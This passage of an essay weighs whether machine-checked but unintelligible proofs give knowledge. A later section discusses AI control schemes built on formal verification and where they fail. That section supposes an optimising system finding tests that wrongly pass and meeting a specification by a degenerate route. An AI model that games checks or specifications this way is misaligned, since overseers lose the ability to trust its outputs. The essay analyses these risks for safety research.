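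As an argument about reliability, the 1979 view has not held up well. Fukui says it was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. For the Riemann hypothesis, people examined the statement, reran the checkers, and left the machine to check the steps.

The appeal to independent checking isn't as strong as it sounds either. Scott's *In mathematics, what counts as a proof?* describes a talk in which Kevin Buzzard argued that no single person understands the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A patient reader could in principle check the original Riemann proof too. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, the 17 million lines would take about 16 years. The reader would then have reasons that depended on nobody's word, but might still have no idea why the theorem is true. So if that proof lacks something, it is intelligibility, and being able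 to check the proof independently doesn't provide that.

### Can a checker give people knowledge?

Philosophers had a version of this debate about the four-colour theorem. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people know the theorem only by experiment, because their argument for it assumes that carefully written programs reliably give true answers, and nobody can establish that by pure reasoning.

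Tyler Burge disagreed, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) builds on his reply. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may use a lemma they remember proving that morning. This doesn't make the proof empirical, because memory is a tool for reasoning that people may rely on unless they have grounds for doubt. Burge held that the four-colour program was the same sort of tool, since it carried out steps that its authors understood and could have done themselves, given enough time.

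Suppose that someone trains a neural network to recognize maps that need only four colours, and that it has never been wrong, but nobody knows what procedure it follows. Its track record is evidence, but Duede and Davey don't count it as mathematical knowledge. They argue that if the network also writes a formal proof and a transparent proof checker accepts it, people can know the theorem on that basis, even if nobody understands the network and the proof is too long to read.

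Tymoczko still has a point, because the bugs of 2026 were reasons for doubt, and people responded by fixing and testing software. But what we call this knowledge matters less than how likely it is to be wrong, and a result that several good checkers have accepted is less likely to be wrong than most published theorems.

Duede is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible. People can know from a checker that a theorem is true without having the sort of proof that De Toffoli and Duede want.

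Only the social view's point about usefulness holds up, and DeMillo and Lipton overstate it when they say that a manuscript is worth effectively nothing if a student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. The proof of the unique games conjecture was useful on the first day, but understanding its ideas would make it more useful. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he had no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 families, they could do many new things with them, some of them practical.

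Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the unique games conjecture for much of her career. Her first impressions of the proof suggest that human understanding of it may be far off. She called its central construction "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help, though she also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

### Acting on results nobody understands yet

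Some AI safety researchers want to base the control of powerful systems on accepting results before anyone understands them. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed an early version in *Provably safe systems* (2023). A powerful AI system would write programs and formal proofs that the programs meet human specifications. A small, trusted checker would verify the proofs, and the hardware would run only programs with verified proofs. People wouldn't have to understand the programs or trust the system that wrote them.

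David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their version has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks against the model whether the AI's actions would meet the specification. The British research agency ARIA has funded similar work under the name Safeguarded AI.

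The proposal is right to ask for proofs and not just tests. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad design in 10,000. That error rate is acceptable when the designs come from an engineer who makes an occasional mistake. But a system that tries a million bad designs will find about 100 that pass. This can happen without any ill intent if the system is rewarded for passing. The program that beat KataGo found its weakness by this kind of search. If a checker passes no invalid proofs, the same kind of search can't find one that gets through.

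The weak points are then the specification and the model of the world. A system that has to satisfy "never overflows" may well do so by keeping the tank empty. Fetzer's original objection also applies again to physical systems, since a proof can cover a program's effect on a model of a pump but not on the pump itself. The approach is most convincing when the specification is short and clear, as for a program that must never read outside its own memory. It is least convincing for a requirement like "cause no harm", which nobody knows how to specify. People would need to understand a plan to see what the specification had left out.

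The answer also depends a lot on whether people can undo what they do with the result. Say a checked design has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw that the check missed, and using it is worth 1 unit. If the flaw can be fixed at a loss of 10 units, the expected loss is 0.01, and waiting for an explanation makes little sense. If the flaw does permanent damage worth 100,000 units, the expected loss is 100, and the same check is not nearly good enough. Waiting then makes sense, provided the explanation could reveal the flaw.

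Citing a theorem is easy to undo if it turns out to be false, because a formal library lists everything that depends on it. A Go player who trusts a bad move loses a game. A new drug or a change to the power grid is harder to take back, and some uses only look reversible. For example, people can withdraw a flawed encryption method, but an eavesdropper who has recorded old messages can still read them. Kallel and El Louadi therefore want specialists to review the specification behind any AI-proved result that cryptography depends on, however good its certificate. Uses also become harder to undo as people build on them.

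If people never come to understand a checked result, they can still use it but can't adapt it themselves. Engineers who don't know why the tank controller works must ask the AI system for a new one to handle heavier storms, rather than redesigning it. They also become worse at judging whether the new specification is right, since people learn to do that largely by working through designs and proofs. Aaronson notes that people could also leave the understanding to AI models. Mathematics might then keep advancing, but people would have to trust the models' explanations of what the results mean, because a proof checker can't confirm them.

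Mathematicians could also miss better proofs. DeMillo and Lipton report Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for other routes. Moshkovitz, for example, still suspects that the unique games conjecture has a more natural proof, using a construction that specialists already know, but a researcher who might once have spent ten years on that proof now has much less reason to start.
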